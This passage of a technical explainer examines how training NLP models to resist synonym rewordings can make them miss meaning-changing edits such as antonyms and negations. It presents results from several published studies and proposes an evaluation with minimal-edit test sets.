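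| SAFER | 10.6% / 63.3% | 10.0% / 67.2% | 4.8% / 50.1% | 4.9% / 46.1% |
| Balanced (triplet) | 25.7% / 34.3% | 27.5% / 33.0% | 15.7% / 16.2% | 16.9% / 13.0% |

SAFER removed at least two thirds of the cases where swapping in a synonym changed the model's prediction. But the share of antonym swaps that the model missed rose by 5 to 11 percentage points in every column. Accuracy on unaltered examples fell by at most 1.6 points, so an ordinary validation score would hardly have revealed the problem.

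A2T showed no consistent trade-off. The rate of missed antonyms changed by two points or less in three columns and fell by almost nine in the other. A2T also gave less protection against synonyms, so the side effect may grow with the strength of the training. Consistent with this, training SAFER with smaller batches led to fewer synonym flips and more missed antonyms.

Poor synonym lists could also have contributed. SAFER used a word's nearest neighbours in the GloVe embeddings as its synonyms. These embeddings are not counter-fitted, and Chen and colleagues don't mention removing opposites. If the lists included opposites, SAFER directly trained the models to ignore swaps between a word and its opposite, and cleaner lists would reduce the harm.

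The rates are probably too high, because an antonym doesn't always change the correct answer. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still implies a plan for outdoor activities if "great" becomes "bad". They excluded the labels that an antonym was least likely to change, but don't report having people check the rest. The increases in the rates are more informative than the rates themselves, since every model faced the same kind of attack.

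The trade-off also depended on the type of edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, SAFER made the models worse at detecting duplicate questions but had no significant effect on natural language inference.

Wang, Ding and colleagues had found a weaker version of the same pattern with FreeLB, which perturbs embeddings. They tested it on TextFooler's rewordings and on contrast sets, which are test examples that people have edited slightly so that the correct label changes.

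| Model and data | Rewordings: ordinary → FreeLB | Contrast set: ordinary → FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 88.7% → 91.9% | 89.8% → 87.7% |
| BERT, inference | 48.6% → 56.1% | 73.0% → 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 93.9% → 95.2% | 93.0% → 92.6% |
| RoBERTa, inference | 55.1% → 58.1% | 75.2% → 74.6% |

In all four cases, accuracy on the contrast sets fell by less than accuracy on the rewordings rose. RoBERTa's drops are individually too small to mean much. But people wrote the edits in the contrast sets, so wrong labels are less of a concern than with automatic antonyms.

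### Training on both kinds of edit

A developer can't correct overstability by adding more rewordings, because a rewording keeps its seed's answer and a meaning-changing edit must not. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, used a different loss for each. Their chatbots gave technical help with Ubuntu, a computer operating system. For rewordings, they trained on the altered message with the original reply. For edits such as "install" to "uninstall", nobody had written a suitable new reply, so they penalised the old one:

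max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s)).

Here s is the original message, a is the altered one, t is the reply to the original, and M is a margin, set at 0.1. The penalty is zero once t is sufficiently less probable after a than after s.

Before this training, negating verbs or inserting antonyms didn't significantly change how well the replies matched those expected for the original messages. Afterwards, the match got worse, as intended. For one chatbot and negated messages, the F1 score for technical actions fell from 6.06 to 5.01. This shows only that the replies changed, not that they suited the altered messages. After one message that advised against reinstalling a program, the retrained chatbot wrote "I don't know how to do that" twice in the same sentence. Niu and Bansal didn't test whether training against one fault made the other worse.

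For inference, a program can often work out the new label after a sentence is changed. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (2018) describes changing "A woman is using a large umbrella" to "A large umbrella is being used by a woman", which keeps the label. Swapping the two nouns gives "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", which contradicts a text that supported the original. The argument for including both kinds of change is that passive sentences alone would not teach a model that word order matters. The table shows accuracy before and after training on both.

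| Model | Passive sentences | Reversed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 83.0% → 73.3% | 1.1% → 50.4% |
| ESIM | 80.8% → 86.7% | 1.4% → 98.3% |
| Fine-tuned transformer | 84.3% → 89.2% | 5.4% → 99.2% |

Decomposable Attention ignores word order by design, so more training data can't enable it to recognize reversed sentences. It was no better than chance at identifying them, and its performance on the passive sentences got worse.

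The scores of 98% and 99% overstate the models' ability, because many reversed sentences are absurd. A model that never saw the accompanying text classified 96% of them correctly. Swapping people's names produces more plausible sentences, such as "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name". Training raised ESIM's accuracy on these from 3% to 62% and the transformer's from 0% to 75%, though the test had only 69 examples. The experiment didn't include a model trained on passive sentences alone, so that part of the argument remains untested.

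Chen and colleagues' remedy, balanced adversarial training, combines both kinds of edit in a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of texts together inside the model and pushes others apart. To the ordinary loss, the triplet version adds

λ · max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant)),

where d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, x_syn and x_ant are versions with synonyms and antonyms, m is a margin and λ sets the weight. If d runs from 0 to 1 and m is 1, the term reaches zero only when the synonym version coincides with the original and the antonym version is as far away as possible.

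The remedy cut missed antonyms by about 40% on inference and about two thirds on duplicate questions, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. It also reduced synonym flips compared with ordinary training, but by much less than SAFER did and by less than A2T did in all four columns. Developers still have to choose which kind of protection to favor, but the trade-off is less severe.

The antonyms in training and testing both came from WordNet, so the results don't show whether these models would also detect a negation or a swapped name. On inference, the test counts any new prediction as a success, so a change from "follows" to "undetermined" passes even if the right answer is "contradicts".

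Training a model to withstand rewordings may not have to make it overlook changes in meaning. CLINE, a method from Wang, Ding and colleagues, gives RoBERTa further general training on sentences paired with versions that use synonyms or antonyms. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.7% on TextFooler's rewordings and from 93.0% to 93.9% on the contrast set. These gains are small, and some of them could come from the extra 30,000 training steps.

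### Large language models

Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off in a large language model by counting the meaning changes it misses before and after training it to answer consistently across rewordings. Several recent methods provide that kind of training. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that its training raised a paraphrase-consistency score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2.186 to 2.629. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes training against worst-case changes to a model's internal representations, which stand in for paraphrases, so the argument about distance applies to it quite directly. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applies consistency training to guard models, which screen text for harmful content. Overstability would be a serious problem there, since a single word can make a harmless request harmful.

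The closest measurement comes from *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four training methods it compared made the models follow wrong hints less often, but correct hints lost about as much influence. On questions that the models got wrong without a hint, the drop for correct hints differed from the drop for wrong ones by between −2 and +7 percentage points. Training targets that took the hint's correctness into account mainly weakened the protection against wrong hints.

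This is a similar side effect, but it is more clearly a fault. An antonym changes the right answer, so a model that ignores it makes a mistake, whereas a model that ignores a correct hint has arguably done nothing wrong, because a hint is not evidence.

Large language models can overlook changes in meaning without any such retraining. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 programming problems in which they had swapped words such as "max" and "min". A program that followed the new wording should fail the original problem's tests, but only 54% of the programs did. Even this figure includes programs that failed because of ordinary errors. However, the prompts still contained the original function name, which may have contradicted the new wording. With a neutral name, the figure was about 66%.

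A model can also handle paraphrases well yet overlook changes in meaning. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four models on altered school arithmetic problems. The stronger models coped well with paraphrases, but all four did poorly when an edit gave the problem an impossible premise, often calculating an answer instead of pointing out that the premise was impossible. Neither study shows whether consistency training would make such failures more common, and neither includes the strongest models of late 2026.

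### A second test set

A developer can check for the trade-off by testing the old and retrained models on minimal edits that should change the answer, alongside the usual rewordings:

1. Use the same held-back seed examples for both sets.
2. Have someone make the smallest edit to each seed that changes the correct answer, and record the new answer. If the training used synonyms, include antonyms, but also negations, numbers and swapped names.
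3. Have a second person label each edited text without seeing the original, and discard the cases where the two disagree.
4. Count how often each model gives the new answer, and separately how often it keeps the old one. A model that switches to a third answer has noticed the edit but misunderstood it.
5. Count the seeds for which the model gets the original, the rewording and the edit all right.

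Changing almost any number in a math problem changes the answer, so it is more useful to compare edits that the original method still solves with edits that need a different method. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) describes a set of problems of each kind.

The final count prevents a gain on one set from hiding a loss on the other, as in this invented example:

| | Old model | Retrained model A | Retrained model B |
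|---|---|---|---|
| Originals correct | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Rewordings correct | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| Meaning-changing edits correct | 70% | 58% | 72% |
| All three correct | 45% | 46% | 55% |

Model A looks best on rewordings alone, but it has mostly exchanged one fault for the other.

The second set needs to be fairly large. SAFER raised the share of antonym edits that BERT missed on natural language inference by about six percentage points. If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about five points with 200 edits and about two with 1,000, so a six-point change could easily go unnoticed with only 200.
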